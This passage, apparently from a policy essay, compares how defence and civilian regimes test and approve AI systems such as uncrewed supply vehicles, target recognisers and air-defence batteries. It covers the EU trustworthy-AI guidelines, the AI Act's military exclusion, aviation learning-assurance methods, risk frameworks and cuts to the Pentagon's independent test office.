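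A military vehicle that halts near the front may be an easy target. Suppose that twenty supply vehicles each drive 200 kilometres a day, and that dust or smoke makes each one stop every 50 kilometres. That is 80 stops a day, which would be a nuisance in a city. If an enemy drone finds and hits a vehicle in 1 per cent of them, the army loses about four vehicles every five days. The vehicle therefore has to choose between stopping, reversing, turning off the road and carrying on, depending on where the enemy is. Testers have to validate this choice as a second decision, with all the difficulties of the first.

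Stopping is less serious when the vehicle has no crew. If it carries only water and ammunition, stopping endangers nobody on board, and an army may reasonably prefer losing a truck and its load to running over a soldier. The delay could still harm troops waiting for the ammunition. If the vehicle is bringing back wounded people, stopping puts them at risk too.

A weapon's usual fallback is to hold fire, and Directive 3000.09 relies on it. This is generally safe for an attacking weapon but not for a defensive one. After the second Patriot shooting, the US Air Force allowed batteries to fire only with its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a battery to get that authorisation, and Hawley writes that the decision in effect "took Patriot out of the fight". No more Iraqi missiles came, so nobody found out how much harm the fallback would have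 done. Hawley accepts that defence against a large missile attack requires a high degree of automation.

### Daily driving and rare wars

Waymo's fleet adds millions of miles to its record every week, on streets much like those it will drive next week. Patriot's nine missile engagements in 2003 came twelve years after its previous war and involved different missiles. According to the Defense Science Board, the 2003 missiles were relatively slow and did not break up in flight, whereas Iraq's Scuds had broken up in 1991. Hawley believes that Patriot's success in 1991 made the army complacent, and that the army then reduced the experience and training of Patriot crews.

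Exercises fill part of the gap. In November 2025, soldiers of the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, who play the enemy at the US Army's National Training Center in California, used RACER vehicles for long-range reconnaissance in a live exercise against other troops. DARPA quotes a sergeant who was pleased with them, but gives no figures for distance or failures. Such an exercise is a better test than an empty course because the other side is trying to win, but it covers only one kind of terrain, and the opponents aren't trying to destroy the vehicles with real weapons.

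*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) explains why a narrow range of trials can mislead even when the training data are varied. Its example is a weapon trained on many landscapes but validated only in temperate parts of Europe. By adjusting the weapon after each trial, engineers gradually fit it to Europe, so it may perform worse in the tropics even though its training set included pictures of them.

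The war in Ukraine provides the strongest evidence against the claim that combat data are scarce. Since 2022 both sides have flown far more drones than in any earlier war, and many of the drones send back video. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list several systems with AI or autonomous functions in use there, including the Russian Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target and reportedly can select it autonomously, and the Estonian THeMIS ground vehicle, which can navigate by itself. A developer with access to the drone video could train and test a detector on real vehicles under real camouflage, which was hardly possible ten years ago.

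The public evidence from Ukraine mostly shows that armies use these systems, not how often the systems make mistakes. Simmons-Edler and colleagues mark the Lancet drone as "deployed" but have no error rate for it. Video is also a biased sample because the recording stops when jamming cuts a drone's link, which leaves the least footage of the conditions testers most need to see. A robotaxi company can send someone to the scene of every crash, but after a drone strike, often nobody can go to the wreck to check whether the vehicle was a rocket launcher or a decoy, or who was inside.

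Data from Ukraine will also become outdated faster than a taxi company's. Drivers in Phoenix will behave next year much as they do now, whereas each army in Ukraine changes its camouflage, jammers and tactics because the other side learns to counter them. Last year's footage may be a fair starting point for a later war in Ukraine's forests and fields, but most of it would not represent conditions at sea or in a desert.

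## The EU Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI compared with defence requirements

The rules described so far apply to military equipment or to road vehicles. In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI published guidelines for all kinds of AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, had set up the group the year before with 52 experts from companies, universities and campaign groups. The group received more than 500 comments on its first draft, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

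The guidelines have no legal force. They describe trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, but their seven requirements cover only the ethical and robust parts, leaving the law to legislators. To help developers check their systems, the High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote a list of questions, tested it with companies in 2019 and revised it. The final version is *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). Developers assess themselves, and they may skip questions or add their own. The group does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements. If the delivery van's developer has never tried to attack its own detector, it can answer "no" to that question and continue the assessment.

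The guidelines' short passage on testing largely agrees with the US Department of Defense's later guidebooks. Traditional testing is not enough for AI, and some failures appear only with realistic data. Developers should start testing early, test the data and the whole system as well as the model, and keep testing after release. The group also wanted a diverse set of people to design and run the tests. For example, a tester who uses a wheelchair might think of trials for the van that others would miss.

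The guidelines discuss autonomous weapons in one paragraph, in a list of concerns, and contain no tests for them. The group feared an arms race and a loss of human control, and it supported the European Parliament's 2018 resolution calling for an international ban on weapons without meaningful human control. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that an earlier draft had made autonomous weapons a "red line", and that members from industry had insisted on removing the phrase.

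### Seven requirements beside the American and NATO principles

The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, after an advisory board worked on them for 15 months, and reaffirmed them in 2021. The department's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* gives their wording. NATO adopted six principles in 2021 and confirmed them in 2024. *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a white paper from the EU's European Defence Agency, describes NATO's principles as a baseline that doesn't override members' national or international obligations.

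| EU requirement | Closest US principle | Closest NATO principle |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Responsible, governable | Responsibility and accountability, governability |
| Technical robustness and safety | Reliable | Reliability |
| Privacy and data governance | Traceable, for data sources only | Explainability and traceability, for data sources only |
| Transparency | Traceable | Explainability and traceability |
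| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Equitable | Bias mitigation |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | None |
| Accountability | Responsible, traceable | Responsibility and accountability |

NATO's remaining principle is lawfulness, which the EU guidelines treat as a precondition.

All three sets of principles provide for human oversight. ALTAI distinguishes a human in the loop, who can intervene in every decision, a human on the loop, who can intervene during design and then monitors the system, and a human in command, who decides whether to use the system at all. Its questions cover whether these people are trained, whether they can stop the system safely, and whether users might rely on it too much. The American and NATO principles require that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Defence has stricter training requirements. Under Directive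 3000.09, senior officials must verify that operators are adequately trained before approving an autonomous weapon for fielding. The EU guidelines do more to protect people other than operators, who should know when they are dealing with an AI system and should not be manipulated by it. None of the principles specifies how quickly an overseer must be able to react.

Defence requirements for resisting attacks are also stricter than ALTAI's. ALTAI covers tampering with training data, inputs designed to fool a model, and attempts to work out its parameters. One of its questions is whether developers have had a team attack the system, and a company could truthfully answer "yes" after a single afternoon of testing. Directive 3000.09 requires trials in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts, and the British directive JSP 936 requires verification by an independent team. The American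 principle of reliability adds that a system must have "explicit, well-defined uses" and that testing must cover those uses throughout the system's life. Neither the American principles nor ALTAI contains a pass mark. ALTAI's questions on accuracy cover whether low accuracy could do damage, but the developer decides how much accuracy is enough.

The American and NATO principles do not include privacy. The van films thousands of passers-by a day, and under the guidelines its developer should protect those recordings and control who can see them. A supply vehicle's cameras record villagers just as thoroughly. The European Defence Agency lists confidentiality among the desirable properties for military AI, but defines it as keeping information from unauthorised people, which protects an army's secrets more than the villagers' privacy. JSP 936 is more specific than the guidelines about data quality,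 however, because it sets out how projects must divide their data between training and testing, while the guidelines require good data only in general terms.

Both sides want good records of how developers built a system, but for different readers. Under the American principle, "relevant personnel" must understand the technology and have auditable data sources and design procedures. Under the guidelines, developers should also explain a decision in a way that suits the person concerned, such as a pedestrian the van has hit. An army might keep the equivalent explanation secret. The European Defence Agency acknowledges that secrecy often conflicts with transparency, and suggests protocols to protect sensitive information while keeping enough of it available for accountability. The suggestion seems reasonable but is hard to test. Nobody has defined what makes an explanation good enough either,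 and a map of the pixels that most influenced the detector might satisfy an engineer but mean nothing to the pedestrian.

Fairness overlaps with safety, since a detector that misses wheelchair users is both unfair and unsafe. The American principle requires deliberate steps to minimise "unintended bias", and NATO's is similar. The word "unintended" is needed because a target recogniser is supposed to treat tanks differently from vans. Under the EU guidelines, AI should also be accessible to people with disabilities, and developers should involve the people it affects. The van's developer could invite wheelchair users to help plan its trials, but an army can't easily consult people who live where it may one day fight. None of the principles sets a maximum gap in miss rates between groups. A developer that reduces the detector's miss rate for wheelchair users from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000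 has taken deliberate steps and can say that it followed the American principle, even if the detector misses only one walker in 10,000.

Societal and environmental well-being has no direct military counterpart. ALTAI has sections on the environment, on work and skills, and on society and democracy, so the van's developer should consider what happens to delivery drivers. MIL-STD-882E counts environmental damage as a mishap, and the law of war limits civilian harm in an attack. But neither covers slower effects, such as cheap uncrewed vehicles possibly making governments more willing to go to war. The European Defence Agency lists sustainability, but by that it mostly means using less energy.

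On accountability, defence is stricter about who takes responsibility. MIL-STD-882E requires a named official to accept the remaining risk, and Defence Standard 00-56 provides for accountable persons. The European Defence Agency notes that military AI usually involves a formal transfer of risk and ownership from the supplier to the user, because only the state may use force. The guidelines are stricter about outsiders. They call for access to redress for people harmed by a system, whereas a villager injured by the supply vehicle may never learn which official accepted the risk. The guidelines also call for auditors to be able to assess algorithms, data and design, especially in critical applications.

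### The American principles since January 2026

The US principles are harder to interpret than their wording suggests, because the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has changed its priorities. Its AI strategy of 9 January 2026 lists test and evaluation and certification among the areas where it wants to eliminate "blockers" (Department of War, 2026). The department accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Much of Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so on a literal reading the board could waive parts of it, though the strategy does not mention the directive. The board cannot waive operational testing of major programmes, which Congress has required by statute.

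Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out that the strategy neither mentions the ethical use of AI nor explicitly cancels the department's preference for human control. Commanders could therefore interpret their duties differently. The article calls this preference "meaningful human control", but the directive uses the vaguer phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

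The status of the equity principle is the most doubtful. The strategy bans models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that buyers received guidance on "ideological neutrality" in October. That concern applies more to chatbots, which answer questions, than to person detectors. Measuring whether a detector misses some groups more often than others is ordinary safety testing, and the strategy does not forbid it. But the strategy also orders officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it, and a cautious programme manager might avoid a test labelled as a "bias" test.

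The principles still formally apply. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026 by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, says the department's approach to responsible AI is a way of implementing them. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February. That month, the office responsible for overseeing responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. The GAO recommended that the department address the shortage and set roles and a meeting schedule for the forum where officials discuss these issues. Eisner reports that the projects it examined included weapons for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage, so the shortage affects weapons as well as office software.

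### What the AI Act made binding

The EU turned parts of the guidelines into law with the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI and applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Their developers must manage risks throughout a system's life and use data that represent the people it will be used on and the places where it will operate. They must also keep technical records and automatic logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The guidelines' requirement on society and the environment stayed mostly voluntary.

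The EU AI Act is more specific about testing than the guidelines. Developers must test a high-risk system against measures and thresholds they defined in advance, and state its accuracy in the instructions. This prevents them from setting a threshold after seeing the results. But they still decide what the threshold is, because the Act requires only that accuracy be "appropriate".

European standards bodies were supposed to supply more detail by 30 April 2025. The European Defence Agency reported that they were running late, and that companies might have little time to apply the standards before the duties began in August 2026. An EU amendment in force since July 2026 then postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as ranking job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws (National Law Review, *EU Digital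 Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Neither date has much effect on the delivery van, because the Act imposes almost none of these duties directly on road vehicles or civil aircraft. Instead, the Commission must take them into account when it writes new rules under the laws on vehicle type approval and aviation safety. Unless the Commission adds the duty to type approval, a company whose detector decides whether a van brakes for a child will not have to show that its data are representative, although a company whose software ranks job applicants will.

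The Act does not apply to AI used "exclusively for military, defence, or national security purposes", whether an army or a private contractor does the work and however dangerous the system is. An armed supply vehicle is outside the Act, and so is the software that schedules its oil changes, as long as both serve only the army. The European Defence Agency's white paper is not quite consistent about this. It describes the Act as not mandatory for military applications, but further down the same page it treats good data governance as part of how defence organisations comply with the Act.

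### The European Defence Agency's white paper

The agency published its white paper in May 2025 to help fill this gap. A volunteer group wrote it, and ten of the sixteen authors worked for companies, including Airbus, Thales and the missile maker MBDA. The recommendations do not bind member states. They are useful mainly because they set out how a defence ministry might buy an AI system and what it should know before accepting one.

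In the proposed process, a programme assesses the risks of the AI before the critical design review, when engineers settle the detailed design. It links each risk to one or more properties that testers can measure, and the designers add a safeguard. Testers then run trials to measure whether the safeguard worked, and the military decides whether to accept the remaining risk. For the supply vehicle, one risk is that the detector misses people in dust. The property is robustness, the measure could be the miss rate at twenty metres in dust of a stated thickness, and the safeguard is the laser scanner. The process resembles MIL-STD-882E, but it requires engineers to decide how to measure an AI failure while they can still change the design.

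The paper lists more than 35 such properties, including "specifiability", the extent to which a list of requirements can correctly and completely describe an AI component. The person detector would rate poorly on specifiability, and a programme that had to record this early might spend more on independent safeguards.

The European Defence Agency also looked for existing standards to build on. Its annex to the paper lists 56, including one for railway signalling, all from civilian bodies. Going by the publication dates in the annex, half were still unfinished. Most of the work on trustworthy AI covers only supervised learning, in which a model trains on labelled examples. According to the paper, these standards miss two military needs: training with very little data and approving frequent updates in stages.

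The agency recommends considering the EU guidelines, among other frameworks, and AI4DEF, an EU-funded defence project, has adapted ALTAI for military use. The adaptation cannot be simple, because much of ALTAI depends on the assumption that a developer means no harm to anyone the system affects. That assumption does not hold for weapons, and the agency's list of those an AI system may affect includes opponents as well as allies and neutrals.

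### Borrowing from civil aviation

The white paper's proposed engineering lifecycle comes from civil aviation. Engineers often draw the development of ordinary software as a V. They work down the left side from the system's requirements to detailed design, then up the right side, testing each level against the requirements opposite. In 2020, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the AI company Daedalean proposed a W for learned software, made of two Vs in sequence. In the first V, engineers write requirements for the learned component and its data, collect the data, train the model and test it. In the second, they put the trained model on the aircraft's computer and test it again, because converting it to run there may have changed how it behaves.

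An industry committee has been turning this into a standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Three engineers at Airbus Defence and Space, de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, examined whether military aircraft could use the draft and presented their results at a German aerospace congress in 2025. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* works through two invented examples. European aviation safety law does not cover military aircraft, so each country approves its own, but military authorities often adapt civil standards. EASA is adding the AI Act's requirements to its rules for civil aviation, so a military programme that borrowed those rules would indirectly adopt some of the Act's requirements.

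In one example, a tanker aircraft refuels F-15 and F-16 fighters in flight, and a neural network finds the fighter in pictures from the tanker's cameras. The engineers start with a requirement that the network work under clear and cloudy skies. They refine this into four lighting conditions, from cloudy morning to sunny afternoon, and then require each condition to make up a quarter of the pictures. A tenth of the pictures must contain no fighter. The engineers specify the example pictures instead of describing an F-16 in pixels, and a reviewer can check by counting that the pictures meet these requirements.

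The network draws a box around each fighter. To judge whether the box is close enough, testers divide the area where it overlaps the correct box by the total area the two boxes cover. If both boxes are ten units square and the drawn one is two units too far to the left, they overlap on 80 square units and cover 120, which gives 0.67. The refuelling requirement averages the network's score over ten thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95. This box would count as correct at only four of them, which is a reasonable standard when a fuel boom has to meet an aircraft.

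The other example is a drone that recognises eight types of target, including tanks, missile launchers and airfields, in infrared images. Here a box needs an overlap of only 0.5, because an operator looking for a tank doesn't need its exact outline. The score is an average over all target types, so a recogniser that scores 0.95 on seven types and 0.15 on missile launchers still averages 0.85.

The two examples also show how requirements can get lost as engineers refine them down the V-model. The original requirement is that the drone must work in deserts, mountains, cities, coasts and forests. The refined version lists snow, forest, sea, mountains and cities, and each must supply a fifth of the pictures, which leaves out deserts. A recogniser trained on these pictures could pass every test of its data and still fail in a desert. These are only illustrations, and a real programme would review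 the requirements at this point, but the omission shows why that review is needed.

Civil aviation assigns software a level of rigour from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. De Cacqueray and colleagues put the refuelling network at D and the target recogniser at E, because a human operator makes the decisions. They still recommend following the W for the recogniser, to make sure it is effective. Under MIL-STD-882E the same recogniser could rank much higher. If a mistake could lead an operator to attack a bus, the severity is catastrophic. The software's criticality index is then 3 if it only informs the operator, or 1 if the operator has to respond at once. Civil aviation's scale deals mainly with flight safety, so a military programme that adopted it unchanged would apply the least rigour to the component most likely to contribute to an unintended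 engagement.

De Cacqueray and colleagues conclude that the W could be applied to both examples, with some changes. An air force may keep secret where it plans to fly, so the manufacturer may define the wrong operational design domain and train on the wrong pictures. They suggest involving the air force in the training and filling gaps with synthetic data. Enemies also use decoys and infrared jammers, and keep changing them. In the example, decoys appear in 10 per cent of most data sets and in 40 per cent of the pictures used to test robustness. Frequent updates would also help, but an air force might need them more often than the civil process can approve them, and the draft standard does not cover models that learn in flight.

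The study is useful evidence that engineers can write requirements for a learned military component in the civil format, but much weaker evidence that a component developed this way would be good enough. The minimum scores in its requirements are placeholders, and "robust against decoys" has no numerical threshold. The study was also written by employees of a manufacturer that already certifies civil and military aircraft and would benefit from using one process for both.

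### When military software enters civilian use

The word "exclusively" in the AI Act's military exclusion matters most when military software is also put to civilian use. Suppose a company develops software for an army to find people in drone video. The Act does not apply while only armies use the software. If border police start to use it, it becomes a high-risk system, and under the Act's preamble, whoever puts it to the new use must make sure it complies. If the company sells it to both the army and the border police from the start, the company must make sure it complies, although the army's use remains outside the Act.

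Supporters of the exclusion consider this enough. National security is the responsibility of member states, and the Act's preamble describes international law as the more suitable framework for the use of lethal force. They argue that civilians get the Act's protection as soon as the software is used on them for civilian purposes, and that armies don't have to publish anything that would help an enemy.

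During negotiations on the Act, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil-liberties group, opposed a blanket exclusion for national security. Such groups worried that the police could avoid the Act by describing surveillance as national security. The drone video makes this plausible, because a government could describe the same border flight as migration control or as a defence against sabotage. The Act's high-risk duties would apply only if the government described it as migration control.

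There is also a practical objection. Even if everyone is honest about the purpose, the border police would need records of the training data, which may be secret, incomplete or lost. They could commission new tests, but tests alone cannot show where the training pictures came from. Military developers, by contrast, worry that they will have to satisfy two sets of rules for one product. The European Defence Agency lists this "dual compliance" among the effects of AI that it analyses.

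Both sides have a point, but the objection about records seems more serious for validation. The army's test results cover soldiers and vehicles on a battlefield, while the police would be looking at families, some hiding and some ill, so the software would need new trials whatever the law required. A company that expects civilian customers could make those trials much easier by documenting its data to the Act's standard from the beginning, provided the army would let it hand the documents over.

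## Are defence standards stricter than civilian ones?

People often say that defence standards are stricter than civilian ones, usually because weapons are more dangerous than cars. The claim is hard to assess as it stands, because a rule can be strict in one respect and lax in another. Directive 3000.09 requires trials against an enemy who adapts, which no car standard does. But it sets no limit on how often a weapon may attack the wrong target, and one official can waive its senior reviews. It helps to split "stricter" into six narrower questions:

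| Question | Defence practice | Civilian practice | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much risk may remain? | US: whatever the responsible official accepts. UK: as low as reasonably practicable | A criterion that the developer or regulator sets in advance, such as a competent human driver | Civilian, at least in peacetime |
| What conditions must testers cover? | Realistic conditions, including an enemy who adapts | The operational design domain and foreseeable misuse | Defence |
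| Who judges the evidence? | Officials of the ministry that wants the system | EU: an approval authority. US: the manufacturer | Varies by country |
| Does the rule bind? | Mostly through contracts and internal orders | EU: by law. US: by law, but with no federal rule on automated driving. ISO and UL standards are voluntary | Civilian in Europe |
| Can someone waive it? | Often, for urgent need | Sometimes, usually in public | Civilian |
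| Can outsiders see the results? | Rarely | Crash reports, but seldom the full safety case | Civilian |

Tolerated risk is the hardest of these to compare, because neither side publishes a maximum miss rate for a learned detector. If 200 supply vehicles each ran for 2,000 hours a year, ISO 26262's strictest target for random hardware faults would allow about one dangerous failure every 250 years. Under MIL-STD-882E, an official with the right authority could accept a risk of one death a year from the same fleet, though most would presumably refuse. Britain's defence rule is closer to civilian practice because it comes from civilian law, which gives employers much the same duty in factories.

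Defence standards are clearly stricter about test conditions, but where they set no pass mark, a poor system can still be approved after a demanding trial. For example, an autonomous gun faces a harder trial than a delivery van ever will, but officials may approve it even if it fails against foil blankets one time in five.

The independence of reviews varies more between countries than between military and civilian systems. Reviews of US weapons are more independent than American self-certification but less independent than European type approval, because the officials who conduct the senior reviews work outside the programme that developed the weapon but inside the department that wants it.

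A carmaker that sells an unapproved vehicle in the EU breaks the law. A US weapons programme that ignores Directive 3000.09 disobeys an internal order, which may end somebody's career, but a civilian injured by the weapon can't enforce the directive in court. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the current version replaced "shall", which indicates a legal obligation, with "will". A Pentagon official told campaigners that the department was only following its style guide. The change probably makes little difference to programme managers, who have to follow the directive either way. It matters more that the secretary of defense can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress.

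Civilian regulators make exceptions too. NHTSA can exempt a limited number of vehicles from its standards, for example to let a company leave out the steering wheel, but it normally publishes the application and invites comments. When the Pentagon waives a senior review, it has to notify Congress but not the public.

Defence and civilian standards differ most in openness. Insurers' researchers could check Waymo's safety record because federal rules required self-driving car companies to report their crashes, but nobody outside government can check the safety record of a US weapon in the same way.

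### Do the usual reasons support lower risk or harder tests?

There are several arguments for holding weapons to a higher standard than cars. Some are reasons to tolerate less risk, while others are only reasons to test more thoroughly.

The most common argument for stricter defence standards is that a weapon's mistakes are more lethal. Suppose that when the van's detector misses someone, the person dies one time in ten, because most people step aside, and that when an armed drone mistakes a family car for an enemy vehicle, it kills three people on average. The drone's mistake is thirty times as harmful, so it has to be thirty times rarer for the two machines to pose the same risk per decision. This is a good reason to demand a much lower error rate and, by the zero-failure formula, about thirty times as many trials, but it isn't a reason to tolerate less risk.

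An enemy who will look for a weapon's weaknesses is a reason to test it harder, but not a reason for armies to accept less risk than delivery companies do. If anything, it is a reason to accept more, since the same weapon will fail more often in war than in trials, and an army that insisted on a delivery van's failure rate might have nothing to field.

The argument from state responsibility only partly supports the view that defence standards are stricter. Under international law, a state answers for violations by its armed forces, and commanders must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. It is hard to see how they could do that with a weapon whose errors nobody has measured, so the law supports thorough testing. However, the law of war tolerates more risk to civilians than any traffic rule, because the rule of proportionality permits some attacks that will foreseeably kill them.

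Danger to one's own troops is a reason to tolerate little risk in peacetime. A soldier at a depot is an employee at work, and gains nothing from being near a truck that sometimes fails to detect people. In combat, the vehicle's risk has to be compared with the risk of sending a crewed truck instead. Suppose enemy drones kill the driver of a crewed truck once in 200 trips, and the uncrewed supply vehicle would run over a soldier once in 2,000. An army that refuses to use the vehicle until the rate falls to one in 20,000 loses about nine more soldiers for every 2,000 trips that crewed trucks make in the meantime.

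The risk of escalation seems the best argument for tolerating less risk than civilian rules do. A warship's automatic gun might start a war if it shot down a neighbour's patrol aircraft during a tense week, whereas a van that hits a pedestrian would not. If one such incident in 1,000 led to a war that killed 100,000 people, each incident would cause an average of 100 deaths in addition to those of the aircraft's crew. The risk matrix in MIL-STD-882E can't express this, because it gives one death and 100,000 deaths the same severity. Nobody can measure the odds of escalation, and range trials can't show how a foreign government would react. The argument therefore supports tight limits on where such weapons may operate in peacetime and a very low tolerance for errors there. It applies much less to a gun that guards a depot far from any border.

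### Braun and colleagues' three kinds of risk

Four engineers at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, who came to the subject from automated driving, published a framework in August 2026 that covers most of these considerations. Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Inherent Risk*, divide the risks around a defence system into three categories:

- Unintended harm that the system causes, such as accidents and collateral damage.
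- Intended harm that the system causes to whatever poses a threat.
- Harm from external threats, such as an enemy missile that nobody shoots down.

Civilian safety engineering deals with unintended harm and assumes less of it is better. Read strictly, its definitions also cover intended harm, so an engineer who applied them to a missile would have to make it less dangerous to its target, which would defeat its purpose. Braun and colleagues therefore leave intended harm to military decisions and the law of war. They include external threats as a third kind of risk because, without such a threat, there is little to justify introducing the risks of intended and unintended harm.

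Their category of unintended harm is wider than "unintended engagement" in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. If an air-defence missile destroys its target and the debris kills a cyclist, the death is unintended harm in their framework, even if the attack was lawful and went as planned. Under the directive, it would count as an unintended engagement only if the collateral damage was excessive.

Their example is a battery of ground-based air-defence missiles. It often has to stand among civilians, because it protects government buildings or power stations. They compare what happens if a government deploys it with what happens if it does not:

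| Kind of risk | Deployed | Not deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended harm | Debris falls on people or property, or a missile launches without a command | Accidents in transport, storage or maintenance |
| Intended harm | The missile destroys the attacker's missile or aircraft | None |
| External threats | Fewer attacks succeed, but the battery may become a target itself and affect escalation | Attacks arrive unopposed |

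Braun and colleagues give no figures, but some invented ones show how the comparison works. Suppose that an attack on a city would kill 40 people if nothing stopped it. With the battery in place, 8 people would die from whatever got through and 2 from debris. The deployed battery also causes an average of 0.05 more accidental deaths a year than it would in storage, whether or not anyone attacks. Leaving out the storage accidents, which happen either way, the expected deaths per year are:

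| Chance of an attack in a year | Not deployed | Deployed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 2.0 | 0.55 |
| 1 in 600 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.008 | 0.052 |

It is hard to know which row applies. Braun and colleagues concede that threat risks are "extremely hard to calculate", because governments can only partly observe threats and have to predict what other people will do. An analyst who puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 20 and one who puts it at 1 in 5,000 will reach opposite conclusions from the same test results, and a ministry that wants the battery can choose the estimate that supports it. The battery may also lower the chance of an attack through deterrence, or raise it by attracting attacks. If it raised the chance from 1 in 20 to 1 in 5, expected deaths would rise to 2.05 a year, which would eliminate the benefit.

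Braun and colleagues maintain that decision-makers have to consider the threat, however uncertain it is. That seems right for the decision to deploy, since leaving the threat out amounts to assuming that it is zero. But an army shouldn't present the resulting balance as a measurement. If the answer changes within the range of plausible threats, officials should publish the range, or at least give it to the people who oversee them.

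Engineers can make many design choices without knowing how likely an attack is. Suppose they can fit a charge that breaks up any interceptor that misses. It cuts deaths from debris from 2 to 1 per attack, but its weight makes the interceptor slightly less effective, so deaths from weapons that get through rise from 8 to 8.8. The total falls from 10 to 9.8, so the charge is worth fitting whether attacks come weekly or once a century. But engineers do need some estimate of the threat to judge a safety lock that prevents accidental launches in peacetime but slows every launch in war.

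Another objection concerns fairness. Braun and colleagues cite Koopman and Widen's warning about "risk subsidy", in which a system with a good overall record still behaves unacceptably in particular conditions, much as Waymo's cars did around school buses. They believe their balance avoids this because the benefit and the collateral damage occur in the same scenario. This isn't convincing when the battery protects a ministry and its debris lands on a housing estate two kilometres away, because the benefit and the damage then fall on different people.

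### Who decides what risk is acceptable

In their comparison of standards, Braun and colleagues find that established civilian safety processes require criteria for acceptable risk, which should ideally reflect what society will tolerate. MIL-STD-882E instead lets the procuring authority decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The manufacturer then has to design something the authority will accept, and the people exposed to the risk may have had no part in the decision.

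The difference is smaller than it sounds. Under ISO 21448, the van's developer chooses its own criterion, and Braun and colleagues admit that such criteria may be unclear, incomplete or unsuited to the risk in question. The US military standard also has a matrix that grades risks, though it doesn't forbid any of them. The main difference is that a civilian developer that follows its standard has to commit to a limit before it sees the results, while a military official may look at the results first and then decide that they are good enough. The civilian process is therefore stricter, but the limit itself could still be generous.

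Leaving the military official some freedom allows for changes in what the public will accept. Braun and colleagues suspect that a public would barely tolerate an accidental launch into a town in peacetime but might judge it very differently under attack. Development can take decades, so a limit written at the start may not suit the conditions in which the system is eventually used, whether peace or war. An army could set separate limits for peacetime and wartime in advance and record who may switch between them. Neither MIL-STD-882E nor Directive 3000.09 requires this.

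Their paper is conceptual, with one example and no data, and it doesn't deal with learning. Its categories still help sort the arguments about weapons that do learn. If a supply vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian and hits them, that is unintended harm. An army that tolerates more of this harm in wartime is making a claim about the external threat, and somebody should have to state that claim.

### Fewer people to check the tests

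The Pentagon's written requirements for testing autonomous weapons have changed little since 2023, but it now has far fewer people to check that programmes meet them.

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the spending watchdog POGO, traces the office's origin to embarrassing failures such as the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun and to rifles that malfunctioned in combat. The armed services run most of their own trials, but the office approves test plans for the programmes on its oversight list and reports independently on the results, so that the people who want a weapon are not the only ones who judge it.

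On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered staff cuts at the office. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), attributes the decision to an internal review that found redundant and non-essential functions. According to Military Times (2025), the office had 94 staff, 82 of them civilians. The order left it with 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, a cut of 51 per cent. The memorandum also ended the office's authority to hire the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise, according to a POGO fact sheet. That could matter a good deal for testing learned software, because few testers have the necessary skills.

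Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year. This is less than 0.03 per cent of the $1.07 trillion that Senate appropriators recommended for defence in 2027, so speed has to be the main justification for the staff cut.

A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*, published on 30 June 2026, found that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests of 173 weapon programmes. That is almost four programmes for each remaining member of staff, including administrators. GAO said the reductions "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

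Programmes on the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route that skips some of the traditional steps, receive the least oversight. Military Times (2026) reports that the oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 such programmes in February 2026, although Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to cover more of them. New drones and software are natural candidates for a fast route, so the programmes with the least predictable components may be among those with the least independent scrutiny.

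Learned components also create more work for the office than conventional components do, because its director has to decide on further tests after updates. If ten programmes each retrained a model every month, the director would have to make 120 of these decisions a year.

Former senior officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that cuts to the US Defense Department's test office could get weapons into service sooner, but at the risk of losing independent oversight (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*). The cuts might not save much time, because the law still requires the office to approve test plans for major programmes, and approval may take longer with fewer people to review them.

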